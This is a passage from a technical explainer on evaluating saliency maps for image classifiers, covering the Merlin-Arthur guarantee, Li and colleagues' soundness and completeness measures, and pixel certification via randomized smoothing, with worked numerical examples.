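Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and both kinds of photograph contain sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin could show Arthur the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and Arthur would learn this code. Morgana can exploit it by showing him the sky from a photograph of a boat. Arthur does better by answering "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, which forces Merlin to show him something that distinguishes the classes, such as the boat.

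Let $\epsilon$ be the share of images on which Merlin fails to convince Arthur or Morgana fools him, when Arthur uses the best strategy against the strongest Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that there is a set containing at least $1 - \epsilon$ of the data on which Merlin's selections determine the class completely.

The restriction to that set is necessary, as a dataset of 14 images shows. In one class, six images each show a different fruit, and the seventh shows six different fish. In the other class, six images each show a different one of those fish, and the seventh shows all six fruits. Merlin can show a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second. This strategy fails only on the crowded image in each class, so $\epsilon$ is 1/7. Yet every fruit and every fish appears exactly once in each class, so seeing a particular one gives no information about the class unless one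 removes the two crowded images.

This addresses the frog problem more directly than a total-variation penalty does, because Morgana is trained to find such masks and Arthur is trained to reject them. But Arthur is a new classifier, so the guarantee can't explain a network that is already in use. The guarantee also concerns how much the selected parts reveal about the true class, not why a classifier made a particular prediction. The theory covers two classes, and the experiments use two small datasets. In practice, Morgana is an algorithm with limited abilities, so the guarantee also depends on how capable it is compared with Merlin.

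### Soundness as credit on useful pixels

Li and colleagues use the words "soundness" and "completeness" differently. They compare the pixels that receive credit in a map with the pixels that the model uses. Soundness is the share of the map's total credit that falls on useful pixels, and completeness is the share of the useful information that lies in credited pixels.

Suppose a map gives pixels A, B and C scores of 5, 3 and 2, and gives D zero. The model gets 4 units of information from A, 1 from B, none from C and 5 from D. Soundness is $(5 + 3)/10$, or 0.8, because C's 2 points are misplaced. Completeness is $(4 + 1)/10$, or 0.5, because the map misses the 5 units from D.

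These definitions come closer to measuring noise, meaning high scores on pixels that the model doesn't rely on. They also use the sizes of the scores, which an insertion test ignores. But they don't involve wrong labels, so a method could do well on them and still produce a convincing mask for "frog".

Nobody knows which pixels a network uses, so Li and colleagues infer them from its accuracy. To test soundness, they add pixels in batches, highest-scoring first, and treat a batch as useless if it hardly raises accuracy. This can misjudge redundant pixels. If A and B are duplicates, B adds nothing once A is present, so the test may treat B's score as a mistake even though the network responds to B on its own. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's contribution may depend on which other features are present, and they try to limit the resulting bias by adding whole batches and stopping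 before accuracy levels off.

Their experiments with a VGG16 on ImageNet include integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values using DeepLIFT's rules. Averaging either method's maps over noisy copies of the image greatly improved their soundness but barely changed their completeness. This suggests that averaging removes misplaced credit without finding many useful pixels that the original map missed. The mask search of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi had high completeness but lower soundness than two methods that compute their scores from the network's hidden layers.

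### Certified pixels

A recent guarantee addresses instability instead of false evidence. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) add Gaussian noise to an image many times, compute a map each time, and record how often each pixel ranks in the top $K$%. They certify a pixel as important if its probability of ranking in the top $K$% exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and as unimportant if its probability of ranking below the top $K$% exceeds $\tau$. Otherwise they leave it undecided.

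The certificate holds for every change to the image whose length, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its coordinates, is less than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $\tau$. The probabilities are estimated from a finite sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level. It applies to the combined result of the noisy maps, not to the original map.

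For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, then $R$ is about 0.10. A change of that length could alter one coordinate by 0.10, or all 150,528 coordinates of a photograph by about 0.00026 each, which is a fifteenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. More noise gives a larger radius, but the network may then behave differently on the noisy copies.

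The procedure works with any saliency method, because it needs only the finished maps. Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods, including gradient-times-input, on five ImageNet classifiers. They conclude that LRP and RISE best balance three measures: the share of pixels they could certify, how well the certified pixels locate the labelled object, and how far the network's confidence falls when those pixels are removed.

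They need these additional measures because stability alone does not show whether a map is right. If a map were always the same blob in the centre of the image, the procedure would certify every pixel in the blob. It could also certify pixels in a mask for "frog" if the search kept finding that mask in noisy copies of the bird image.
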